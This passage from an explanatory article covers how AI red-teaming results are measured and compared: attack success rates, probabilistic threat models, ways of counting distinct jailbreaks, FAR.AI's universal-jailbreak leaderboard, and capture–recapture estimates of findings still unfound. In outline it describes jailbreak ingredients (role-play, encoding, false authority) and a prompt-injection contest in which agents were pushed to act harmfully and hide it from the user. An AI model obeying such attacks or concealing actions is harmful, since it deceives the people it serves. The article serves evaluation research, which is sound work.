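# Comparing AI Red-Teaming Results: Vulnerability Counts, Severity Scores and Reproducibility

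## What red teaming measures, and when two results can be compared

Red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find behaviour that its developer wants to prevent. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the method from the military to cybersecurity and then to AI. Traditionally, a red team reported that a certain attack worked on a certain system and provided a transcript showing how. Red teams now also publish numbers, which other people use to rank models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models partly on whether their refusals hold up under common attack techniques. In June 2026, Anthropic noted that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on an outside company's test of prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material the model reads. Such rankings can be wrong about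 the models, or meaningless if the numbers behind them measure different things.

### The parts of a test

A red team attacks a target system, which is the model under test plus its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), its settings, and any filters and tools. The same model with a different filter is a different target system. The team starts with an attacker goal, the harmful output or action it tries to obtain, such as help building a phishing website. An attempt is one input and the response to it. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for instance by framing the request as role-play.

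A judge then decides whether the response counts as a success. The judge may be a person, another AI model, or a simple rule that looks for phrases of refusal. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of either attacker goals or attempts that succeed. One goal can take hundreds of attempts, so the two rates can differ widely.

Human red teamers write their attacks by hand. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Of these, 38 were manual, and the people involved ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals. The other 190 were automated, with a second model writing the attacks. In many automated methods, that model also reads the target's refusals and tries again. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used this approach on three Anthropic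 models, with 7,826 attacker goals, hundreds of thousands of attempts and no human expert guiding the attacker model. Five judge models from five different companies reviewed every apparent success, and Franco counted only those that at least four confirmed. However, an automated campaign covers only the families of attack that someone has built into it.

Competitions open the work to the public and pay for successful attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest with a $40,000 prize pool, in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Participants had to hide instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent would read while working for someone else. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and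 left no sign of it in its final answer to the user. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that competitions can reflect how real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to the target, which a fixed list of test prompts cannot do. However, organisers have less control over the testing, because participants choose where to direct their effort. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participant randomly anonymised model names to limit this problem.

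### Three uses of a result

The simplest use of a red-teaming result is to prove that a failure exists. CAISI reports that participants found at least one successful attack against every model in the competition. That claim needs only one genuine example per model, regardless of how many attempts it took. The judge's overall error rate doesn't matter either, because a person can check the example by reading the transcript. The developer can then start fixing the failure.

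*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a successful jailbreak demonstrates a vulnerability but does not establish how consistently the attack succeeds across requests and models, or how much effort it takes. Any comparison of red-teaming results depends on that information.

Researchers who invent an attack usually want to show that it beats older ones, but the result can depend on which settings they choose for the older attack. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran PAIR on 100 attacker goals against the small open model Mistral-7B. PAIR is an automated method in which an attacker model keeps revising its prompt based on the target's responses. They tested three prompt templates with one, two or three rounds of revision, for nine settings in total. The best setting succeeded on 69%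 of goals, while the average over all nine was 39.7%.

Maple and colleagues want authors to publish the whole spread, which seems right. The average is not obviously the fairer number, though, because a determined attacker would look for the best setting and the average depends on which settings the researchers chose. Much of the spread here comes from the number of rounds. With three rounds, the three templates reached 53%, 55% and 69%.

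Buyers and regulators are more interested in comparing models. In the competition, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One successful attack per model could not have shown this difference, since every model had at least one. But the difference is useful only if it would persist with other attackers on other days, and the evidence for that is mixed. Dziemian and colleagues caution that participants spread their effort unevenly and that a small number of skilled people had a large influence. They also found that most models faced a similar number of attackers (130 to 160), that models with more attackers did not clearly have higher rates, and that the ranking stayed largely stable through the contest. The ranking is therefore better supported than the percentages, which they say should not be taken as measures of security in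 real deployments.

### From an observed rate to a claim about safety

The most developed account of when such comparisons work comes from Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a position paper by Microsoft researchers that appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025. They ask whether a new jailbreak is better than an existing one if a team tests both on the same system and finds an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.65 for the new one and 0.40 for the old one.

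The claim that 0.65 is larger than 0.40 is descriptive and covers only the attacks, responses and verdicts in this test. "Better" is an evaluative claim, and to support it the team first needs an inferential claim that the difference would also appear in untested cases.

Chouldechova and colleagues explain the steps with a clinical trial. Researchers randomly assign patients to a new treatment or to standard care and follow them for three years. The survival rate is 65% on the new treatment and 40% on standard care. Doctors care about these figures because they suggest how future patients will do. The quantity the researchers want to know, called the estimand, is the true three-year survival rate in the whole patient population, and the 65% is an estimate of it. The evaluative part is the argument that three-year survival is the right sign of a superior treatment, given side effects and cost.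 The researchers would still have to make that argument even if they knew both true rates exactly.

In red teaming, too, a team uses two attack success rates (ASRs) as evidence to compare their estimands, the underlying quantities that the ASRs estimate.

Chance is the most familiar obstacle to comparing two results. Suppose the team tried each jailbreak on its own random sample of 20 attacker goals, and the new jailbreak succeeded on 13 and the old one on 8. The rates are the same as before, 0.65 and 0.40. But an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −5 to +55 percentage points, so the two methods could well be equally good. With 100 goals each, and 65 and 40 successes, the interval narrows to between 12 and 38 points. A larger sample reduces the error due to chance, but it doesn't correct the systematic error that arises when a test measures the wrong thing. Chouldechova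 and colleagues are mainly concerned with this second kind of error.

### The probabilistic threat model

In a clinical trial, the population is fairly clearly people with the disease, but it is less clear what population a list of harmful prompts represents. Chouldechova and colleagues address this with a threat model, a term from computer security for a statement of what attackers want, what they can do and what counts as their success. Their version is probabilistic, so it defines a quantity that can be estimated. It has three parts, written *M* = (*s*, *D*, *C*), and an actual test has to use a more practical substitute for each.

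| Part | What it specifies | What stands in for it in Franco's test |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion, *s* | Which responses count as the unwanted behaviour | Agreement by at least four of five judge models that a response is harmful |
| Distribution of goals, *D* | Which harmful requests attackers make, and how often | 7,826 requests in ten categories of harm |
| Conditions, *C* | What the attacker knows, can use and can spend | Access to the model's text output only, fixed search settings, and a particular attacker model |

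In the simplest case, with one response to each request, the estimand is

α = Pr[*s*(*L*(*P*); *P*) = 1], with *P* drawn at random from *D*.

Here *P* is a harmful request and *L*(*P*) is the target system's response to it. The function *s* equals 1 if the response is unwanted behaviour and 0 if it is not, so α is the probability that a random request from the population gets a harmful response. The red team cannot observe this. It has a list of *n* requests and a judge *J*, and it calculates

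ASR = (1/*n*) × Σ *J*(*L*(*P*ᵢ); *P*ᵢ),

which is simply the number of successes on the list divided by *n*. If attackers get several attempts at each goal, the threat model also needs a rule for combining them, and a different rule gives a different estimand.

The success criterion *s* is an ideal, which Chouldechova and colleagues call an oracle. Where a law or company policy defines the unwanted behaviour, we can think of *s* as the verdict of an expert who applies that policy to the response. A criterion can be perfectly precise and still be useless, as in their example of defining unsafe behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A more realistic example is the common assumption that a model is safe if it refuses, which they say researchers increasingly question.

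The distribution of goals matters most when someone claims that a model is weaker on one kind of harm than on another. If the requests about adult content are easy and those about hate speech are hard, the two rates will differ for reasons unrelated to the model. Chouldechova and colleagues see one clear way to make the comparison meaningful, by drawing both sets of requests from what real users ask. The rates then show which kind of harmful response is more common in use.

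A published result may not mention some of the conditions of a test. Feffer and colleagues tested the effect of the instructions that a red team receives. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises, had a model rewrite them for different harms and levels of detail, and gave the 45 versions to the same attacker model, which produced 22,500 attacks on five target models. When the instructions contained worked examples, 21.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 14.4% when they did not. Changing the type of harm in the instructions changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for changing the target model.

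The type of harm is arguably part of the distribution of goals rather than the conditions. The worked examples came with particular sets of instructions, so something else about those sets may explain part of the gap in these figures. Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret an ASR without the instructions behind it. This is a fair warning about rates from two different teams, but it is too strong for two models that faced identical instructions in one study.

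### Two conditions for a meaningful comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities the two ASRs are meant to estimate are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR validly measures the quantity it is meant to estimate.

The trial lacks conceptual coherence if the researchers compare two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under standard care. It is easy to make the same mistake with red-teaming results. In the prompt-injection competition, attackers succeeded in 0.5% of their attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and achieved 13 of their 37 goals, or 35%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded in 8.5% of attempts and achieved all 37 goals. Someone who took 35% for Claude from one article and 8.5% for Gemini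 from another would wrongly conclude that Claude was more vulnerable, although both numbers are correct. Comparing methods that had different numbers of attempts is misleading in a similar way.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* sets three figures side by side: Anthropic's report of 96% prevention of prompt injection in tool use, an outside finding that about 20% of injection attacks worked on GPT-5, and an OpenAI score of 0.86 for a model's handling of conflicting instructions. The article acknowledges that the metrics and attack methods differ, but still treats the gap as a sign that Anthropic's systems have had more hardening. The figures cannot support that conclusion because they estimate three different quantities.

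A change in the conditions can be harder to spot. Franco tried each of the 7,826 goals with two methods, for 15,652 attack runs per model. Confirmed jailbreaks came to 5.76% of runs against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against the newer Fable 5.1. The goals and judges were the same throughout, but Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a different attacker model, and says plainly that this prevents a clean comparison with Fable 5. Part of Fable 5.1's higher jailbreak rate may come from a stronger attacker. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 does not have this problem, because Franco tested both with the same attacker in the same round.

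Measurement validity can fail even when both teams want to estimate the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues' clearest example involves requests that were meant to be harmful but aren't. In a 2024 comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, Junjie Chu and colleagues used 160 requests intended to violate AI companies' usage policies. Without any jailbreak, models complied with 31% to 52% of them, and with 80% or more in some categories. One request asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the policies would prohibit answering.

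Chouldechova and colleagues also reviewed the ten requests in the political activities category, where Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They judged that complying with one of the requests would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline, and that two were clearly fine. Several requests only ask whether the model *can* do something forbidden, rather than asking it to do so. The high success rate is therefore weak evidence of how easily attackers could misuse the models for political activities. An unreliable judge can also distort a measurement, particularly if it makes more mistakes on one model's responses than on another's.

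Chouldechova and colleagues argue that running an identical test on every model is neither enough for a fair comparison nor always necessary. If a developer has trained its new model on the test questions, the old test no longer measures the same thing. A fair test of toxic speech in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but both sets must follow one definition. Readers often cannot check whether two published results measure the same thing, because many papers define attack success rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their code.

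*Red Teaming*, the 2024 workshop version from which the paper developed, took the stricter position that ASRs generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The later position is more useful because it gives a reason to trust the comparison of Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 more than the comparison of Fable 5 with Fable 5.1. A general warning would treat the two comparisons alike.

### Examples and numbers

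Chouldechova and colleagues also limit their argument by acknowledging that much red teaming serves as what they call an "existence proof". It turns up valuable examples of bad behaviour, including kinds that nobody had thought to look for, and need not produce a measurement. A team with this aim can change its methods halfway through, follow a hunch, or spend a week on one strange response. These are often sensible ways to find problems, but they would ruin an estimate, so counting the results of such a search and comparing the total with someone else's is a problem.

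Red teams mostly publish four kinds of numbers: counts, rates, costs and severity scores. A count is the number of successful attacks, such as the 8,648 in the competition, or of distinct vulnerabilities. Rates are the most common. For example, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, which hosted the competition, gives the chance that a model's safeguards against chemical misuse break within one attempt. In November 2026, that chance was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

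Cost measures how much money an attack takes. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not broken. A severity score rates how much harm a vulnerability could cause. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, recommend scoring the user's request separately from the model's response, and using both scores to decide how serious the finding is.

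## What counts as one vulnerability

Red teams that publish vulnerability counts define one vulnerability differently. Some count every successful attempt, as in the prompt-injection competition. Others count the distinct methods that succeeded, or the weaknesses in the target system that those methods exploited. Totals from the same test can differ tenfold depending on the definition.

### Six ways to count one log

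Suppose a red team tests whether a chatbot will help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and records 20 successful attacks. The team used six prompt templates, labelled A to F, which are reusable texts with a gap for the attacker's goal. Each template uses one technique: role-play, encoding (rewriting the request in a code that filters may miss), or a false claim of authority.

| Template | Technique | Harm domain | Different prompts | Harmful responses |
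|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Role-play | Cyber | 3 | 5 |
| A | Role-play | Chemical | 2 | 3 |
| B | Role-play | Cyber | 2 | 3 |
| C | Encoding | Cyber | 2 | 2 |
| C | Encoding | Chemical | 1 | 2 |
| D | Encoding | Chemical | 2 | 2 |
| E | False authority | Cyber | 1 | 2 |
| F | False authority | Cyber | 1 | 1 |

The team could report any of these totals:

| Unit | What counts as one | Total |
|---|---|---|
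| Harmful response | Each response that the judge marks as a success | 20 |
| Successful prompt | Each exact input that worked at least once | 14 |
| Prompt template | Each reusable text, whatever goal fills the gap | 6 |
| Technique and harm domain | Each pairing of a method with a kind of harm | 5 |
| Technique | Each general method | 3 |
| Underlying cause | Each weakness the developer would have to fix | 2 |

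There are more responses than prompts because the team sent some prompts more than once. The last total depends on how the developer diagnoses the successful attacks. Here the developer attributes the encoding successes to a filter that only recognises plain text, and the rest to a model that gives too much weight to whatever role or status the user sets up. Another engineer might treat role-play and false authority as separate weaknesses and count three instead of two.

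The choice of unit can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second chatbot gives eight harmful responses, and its developer traces them to four causes. The first chatbot looks worse if we count harmful responses (20 against 8) but better if we count causes (2 against 4).

### Why software bugs are easier to count

Software testers have a similar problem. In fuzz testing, a tool called a fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and records the ones that crash it. A single bug can cause thousands of crashes, but testers can check which crashes share a cause after developers patch the code. If a patch for one bug stops 500 of the crashes, testers can count those 500 as one bug.

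In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) used patches to check the automatic rules researchers had used to merge duplicate crashes. One common rule treats a crash as new if the input made the program run through its code in a new way. When they ran two fuzzers on a small program, this rule gave more than 57,000 unique crashes, but nine patches fixed nearly all of them.

Another rule, called stack hashing, compares the chain of function calls under way at the moment of the crash. It overcounted less than the first rule. A bug that would have counted as 500 unique crashes under that rule counted as about 46 under stack hashing. But stack hashing could also undercount bugs. Roughly 16% of the hashes from one bug also appeared with a different bug, so a tester who kept one crash per hash could throw away the only evidence of a separate bug.

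Klees and colleagues found at best a weak correlation between the number of crashes in a run and the number of bugs. Overcounting can therefore change how runs rank, which makes it more damaging than if every run overcounted by the same factor.

Red teams have no equivalent check, because no line of code in a language model makes it vulnerable to role-play. The developer could filter for the exact wording of each successful prompt, in which case the log contains 14 vulnerabilities. Or it could add an output filter that blocks instructions for chemical weapons, however the attacker asked for them. That one repair would stop seven of the 20 successes, across two techniques, but none of the cyber successes. The number of repairs therefore depends on which repairs the developer chooses. Retraining makes repairs even harder to count, because it changes the model's behaviour in many places at once.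 A model's responses also vary between attempts, so an attack that fails once after a repair may still work on the next try.

### Merging duplicates without a patch

Without this check, a red team has to choose a rule for merging successful attacks into findings. The easiest rule is text similarity. Software scores each pair of prompts by how much wording they share and merges pairs that score above some threshold. This catches copies with small edits, but it would count a request in plain English and the same request in Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits) as two findings, because they share almost no wording.

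Clustering by meaning handles paraphrases better. A model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Software then groups prompts with similar embeddings. But the groups may follow the subject of the request instead of the method of attack. In the log above, a clustering program might put all the chemical prompts together, even if they used different techniques.

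In human triage, people read the successful attacks and decide which belong together. A person can see that two very different prompts rely on the same trick, but people also disagree, including about whether a success is worth recording. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave describes reporting what his team considers a high-severity universal jailbreak and hearing that it is not on the developer's roadmap, while another developer treats the same kind of output as a top priority. If each company lists only what it plans to fix, the lists will differ in length even when the evidence is the same.

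Automatic merging needs a threshold, and the threshold sets the count. Take three attacks, each with two ingredients:

1. Encoding and false authority
2. Encoding and an instruction not to refuse
3. An instruction not to refuse and a follow-up question

One way to score the similarity of two attacks is to divide the number of ingredients they share by the number of distinct ingredients across both, a measure called the Jaccard overlap. Attacks 1 and 2 share one ingredient out of three, so they score 0.33, as do attacks 2 and 3. Attacks 1 and 3 score zero. With a threshold of 0.5, there are three findings. With a threshold of 0.3, there is only one, because attack 2 links to both of the others, even though attacks 1 and 3 have no ingredients in common. If every pair in a group has to pass the 0.3 threshold, there are two findings.

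Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a technical report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, avoid the threshold by discounting partial overlap. They compare two models that each have ten working jailbreaks. On one model, all ten are minor variations of a single technique, and on the other they are ten different approaches. The second model is more exposed, because an attacker has ten independent ways in. To capture this, they calculate an effective number of distinct jailbreaks,

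*N* = (Σ *w*ᵤ)² / Σ Σ *w*ᵤ *w*ᵥ *ρ*ᵤᵥ,

where *ρ*ᵤᵥ is the Jaccard overlap between attacks *u* and *v*, and *w*ᵤ is the weight of attack *u*, based on its chance of passing their tests. The double sum covers every pair, including each attack paired with itself. Ten identical attacks give *N* = 1, and ten equally weighted attacks with nothing in common give *N* = 10. With equal weights, the three attacks above give 9/4.33, or about 2.1.

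This correction is sensible, but it depends on how someone has divided attacks into ingredients. A list with separate entries for two kinds of encoding will show less overlap than a list with a single entry for encoding. Timm and colleagues use the correction only when estimating the cost of finding a jailbreak. Their headline counts include every successful attack, including near-duplicates.

### How FAR.AI counted universal jailbreaks

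FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, published in July 2026, is a useful case because Timm and colleagues explain what they counted in unusual detail. They began with 67 ingredients, which they call primitives, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request, and 21 are optional additions, such as a persona or a false claim of authority. Another 17 transform the content, for example by encoding it, and the remaining six are follow-up messages that the attacker sends after the model's first response. A variant is one combination of primitives with every detail fixed, so it corresponds to a prompt template in the log above.

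Timm and colleagues put the number of valid variants at over 100 million. Each of the 21 additions can be present or absent, which gives 2²¹ combinations, or about 2.1 million. Combining these with 23 core strategies gives 48 million variants, before counting any transformation or follow-up.

The researchers tested 1,500 attack variants. For 1,000 of them, a program picked the additions, transformation and follow-up at random. One experienced red-teamer specified the other 500, choosing components that tend to work in practice and leaving out those that seemed likely to fail. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies roughly evenly. None of the attacks adapted to the target's responses, because adaptive attacks would have cost too much to run at this scale.

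The attacker goals covered five harm domains, with 72 goals in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Gleave keeps the domains separate because they correspond to different attackers. People who build ransomware, for example, don't usually build bombs. A variant counted as a universal jailbreak for a model if it succeeded on at least 75% of the goals in at least one domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* compares such a jailbreak to a reusable key, as opposed to a "lucky one-off".

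Timm and colleagues tested the variants in three stages to save money. They first tried each variant on eight goals per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least four. They then tried the remaining variants on 24 other goals and kept those that succeeded on at least 12. Only variants that passed both stages were tested on all 72. This procedure should lose few real universal jailbreaks, because a variant that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage.

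| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

### How the sample and the threshold shape the totals

The random results are best read as percentages, because they estimate what share of all possible variants work as universal jailbreaks. For Grok 4.5 the share was 6.3%, which implies more than six million working variants out of 100 million. It would make no sense to count these as six million vulnerabilities, since they all combine the same 67 ingredients. The 63 working variants in the sample aren't a count of weaknesses either, because that number depends on the sample size. FAR.AI ran 1,000 random variants, and with 2,000 it would have found about 126 that worked.

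The expert-guided counts depend on one person's choices, so they do not estimate a share of any natural population. Grok 4.5 had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini 3.1 Pro in the random sample, but only 1.7 times as many in the expert-guided sample.

Some press coverage gave single totals of 448 jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini. These totals add the counts from the two searches (63 + 385 for Grok and 18 + 231 for Gemini), so they mix a random sample with a deliberately selected one, in proportions that FAR.AI happened to choose.

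The expert-guided search found far more universal jailbreaks from half as many variants, but it may not have found more kinds of weakness. Timm and colleagues compared the average success rates of the two searches in ten combinations of model and domain. The combinations that were weakest against random variants were also the weakest against expert-guided ones, with a rank correlation of 0.93. They conclude that the expert improved attacks on the same weak points. This is plausible because both searches drew on the same ingredients, but the correlation only shows that the same combinations were weak, not that the attacks succeeded for the same reasons.

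Timm and colleagues warn that a model's domain counts add up to more than its overall total, because a variant that is universal in four domains adds one to the total but four to the sum of the domain counts. The expert-guided jailbreaks were more likely to work in several domains, so adding up the domain counts would inflate the expert-guided total more than the random one.

The count also depends on the 75% threshold, which Timm and colleagues give in one place as at least 75% and in another as more than 75%. A variant that succeeded on exactly 54 of the 72 goals would count under the first definition but not the second. Chance can also affect whether a variant near the threshold counts, because a success rate measured on 72 goals has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

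Judging errors make the threshold stricter than it looks. The leaderboard used automated judges, which Timm and colleagues checked against human verdicts on 600 responses. The judges missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. If these error rates applied to every variant, one that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not be counted. It would have to work on about 98% to reach the 75% threshold. In biology, where the judges missed a third of the real successes, a variant that worked every time would be expected to score only 67%.

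The errors can't be spread that evenly, since ten variants passed the threshold in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3. The counts are still probably too low. Timm and colleagues argue that the errors don't affect comparisons between models because the error rates were similar. But they could check the rate of missed successes only for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the sample from the Anthropic and OpenAI models contained no real successes.

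### What the counts are good for

Counts by harm domain can give developers some guidance on what to repair. Expert-guided variants produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, while counts in the other four domains stayed similar or rose. The biology safeguards evidently improved, but the improvement did not carry over to the other domains. A single count per technique would hide this change, which is a reason to count techniques separately in each domain.

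A raw count, such as the total of 63, is a poor guide for choosing between techniques. If the expert puts one ingredient into most of the variants, that ingredient will appear in most of the successes whether or not it helps. Timm and colleagues therefore compare the success rates of random variants with and without each ingredient. Because the program chose the ingredients independently, a difference in success can reasonably be attributed to the ingredient itself. The expert used five ingredients much more often than the random search did, and all five raised the success rate.

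*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also says that every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences already exist. If that is right, a developer needs far fewer than 385 fixes to address 385 universal jailbreaks.

The better argument for counts is that they apply the same standard to every model. FAR.AI points out that AI companies have usually described their safeguards in their own terms, often by comparing a model with its predecessor. On the leaderboard, all four models faced the same variants, attacker goals, judges and threshold, so their vulnerabilities are counted in the same unit, even if that unit is arbitrary.

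The evidence supports the claim that Grok 4.5 was more exposed than Gemini 3.1 Pro to this family of attacks, but not that it was 3.5 times as vulnerable. Grok did worse in both searches. In the random sample, approximate 95% intervals run from 50 to 80 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 variants for Grok and from 11 to 28 for Gemini, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The counts could still be misleading if Grok's 63 jailbreaks were mostly versions of one idea and Gemini's 18 were all different. However, Grok was also easier to break by FAR.AI's dollar estimates, which correct for overlap but depend partly on what each company charges to use its model.

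FAR.AI plans to revise its standard as attacks and defences develop, so a count from a later version will not be comparable with 63 or 18. Other testers avoid the problem of duplicates by measuring something else. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute uses the time it takes to break a model.

Tests with different designs can produce counts that look contradictory but are compatible. FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning fixed attacks that each work on three-quarters of a domain, and found none for Claude Fable 5. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models* (Franco, 2026) concluded that even the best-tested models remain "reliably breakable" under sustained automated attack. The 2.72% success rate for Fable 5 in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* works out at more than 400 confirmed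 jailbreaks, but each of these is a success on a single attacker goal.

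## What a count, or a zero, says about what was not found

Red teams stop when their time or money runs out, so a list of findings is a sample of what the team could have found. A team that reports 40 findings may have found nearly everything its methods can uncover, or only a small fraction of it. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, and their methods can help tell these situations apart. A team that finds nothing needs other methods, because the model could be safe or the test could have been too small.

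### The discovery curve

A discovery curve plots distinct findings against effort, such as attempts or hours. It is steep at first, when almost every success is new, and flattens as the team keeps finding weaknesses it already knows. In an example from fuzz testing, Böhme (2018, *STADS*) ran a fuzzer for a week on a popular image-processing library and counted the different paths that inputs took through the code. The fuzzer found 4,944 paths in the first 12 hours, about 150 more in the next 12, and about 300 more over the remaining six days.

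If two teams find vulnerabilities at the same rate in equally vulnerable systems but one stops testing sooner, their counts will differ. The totals alone don't show whether either team was still finding new vulnerabilities when it stopped.

*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses discovery curves to study AI agents asked for illicit help. The attacker tries one strategy after another on each goal, and the curve shows the share of goals achieved within the first *s* strategies. Two agents can end with the same success rate even if the attacker succeeded much earlier against one of them. The curve can't exceed 100% because the list of goals is fixed, but a team counting distinct findings doesn't know how many there are to find and has to estimate the total.

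### Estimating the missing findings

Böhme proposed treating software testing as the discovery of species. An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest catches the common species many times and some rare ones once or twice, and misses others entirely. In fuzz testing, each input corresponds to an insect and each path or bug to a species. Most of the information about the missing species comes from the rare ones in the sample. Many species probably remain to be found if half of those in the sample turned up only once, but probably very few if every one turned up dozens of times.

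The Good–Turing estimate gives the probability that the next successful attack will reveal a new finding. If a red team has *n* successful attacks, and *f*₁ of its findings occurred exactly once (singletons), this probability is about *f*₁/*n*. The reasoning is to treat a success picked at random from the log as if it were the next one. Its finding would be new only if it appeared nowhere else in the log, which has probability *f*₁/*n*.

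The Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives the total number of findings, including the missing ones:

estimated total = *S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

Here *S* is the number of findings so far, and *f*₂ is how many of them occurred exactly twice (doubletons). Suppose two red teams test two different chatbots.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 200 | 1,000 |
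| Findings | 40 | 60 |
| Singletons | 20 | 5 |
| Doubletons | 10 | 5 |
| Chance that the next success is new (Good–Turing) | 10% | 0.5% |
| Estimated total findings (Chao1) | 60 | 62.5 |

The two chatbots have nearly equal estimated totals of weaknesses, even though Team B found 50% more. Most of that gap probably reflects a difference in testing effort. Team B recorded five times as many successes and had almost stopped finding new weaknesses, while Team A had yet to find about a third of its estimated total.

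These estimates are rough. The usual approximate 95% intervals for Chao1 run from 47 to 99 for Team A and from 60 to 76 for Team B, so Team A's chatbot could easily be the weaker one. For Good–Turing, *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/*n*, which for 200 successes means a typical error of up to 5.5 percentage points. Chao1 is also best read as a lower bound, as *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) mentions in a study of gaps in the data behind machine-learning systems. Some weaknesses are so rare that a few hundred successes give no evidence of them.

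Böhme's week of fuzzing provides a check on Chao1's estimates. After 12 hours there were 447 singletons and 70 doubletons, which gives an estimate of about 6,370 paths in total. After 24 hours there were 95 and 42, which gives about 5,200. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, so the first estimate was about 18% above that count and the second was below it. Böhme suggested that a tester should probably stop at 24 hours, when the estimate implied that the fuzzer had found 98% of the paths. Based on the later count, it had found at most about 95%.

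### Equal effort and overlapping lists

Rarefaction compares two counts by cutting the larger sample down to the size of the smaller one, without estimating the missing findings. In the example, we would draw 200 of Team B's 1,000 successes at random, count the findings among them, and average the counts over many draws. A finding that occurred once in the 1,000 has a 20% chance of appearing in a draw, and one that occurred 20 times is almost certain to appear.

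The table does not contain enough data for this calculation. Apart from the singletons and doubletons, Team B has 50 findings. If each of these occurred about 20 times, rarefaction gives about 52 findings, more than Team A's 40. If ten of them account for 850 successes and the other 40 occurred three or four times each, rarefaction gives about 34. Teams that want others to compare their counts should therefore publish how often each finding occurred.

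Capture–recapture needs two teams that attack the same system separately. Suppose the first team reports 40 vulnerabilities, the second reports 30, and 20 are on both lists. The first team found 20 of the second team's 30, or two-thirds. If it found the same share of all the vulnerabilities, then 40 is two-thirds of the total, which is 60. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate gets the same result by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap (40 × 30 / 20 = 60). Together the teams found 50 distinct vulnerabilities, so by this estimate both missed about ten.

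This reasoning fails if the teams think alike. Red-teamers who have read the same papers will tend to find the same easy weaknesses. If their lists had 28 findings in common, the estimate would be 43, only one more than the 42 distinct weaknesses they had found, however many harder ones remained. If the teams divide the work, their lists will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high.

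The estimate does not show when this happens. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, applied capture–recapture to several incomplete logs to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from all of them. In the main live test, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 valid runs. Theodoro then simulated cases where two of the logs were more likely to lose the actions that the third could not record. When this loss was a fifth higher than for other actions, the interval contained the true number only 18.7% of the time, although it was barely wider than before.

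Theodoro also describes two earlier uses involving language models. One estimated how complete an LLM security audit was by comparing the findings of several approaches. The other estimated how many labelling errors a group of model judges had missed, but the intervals were too wide to improve on a raw count.

### How red teaming breaks the assumptions

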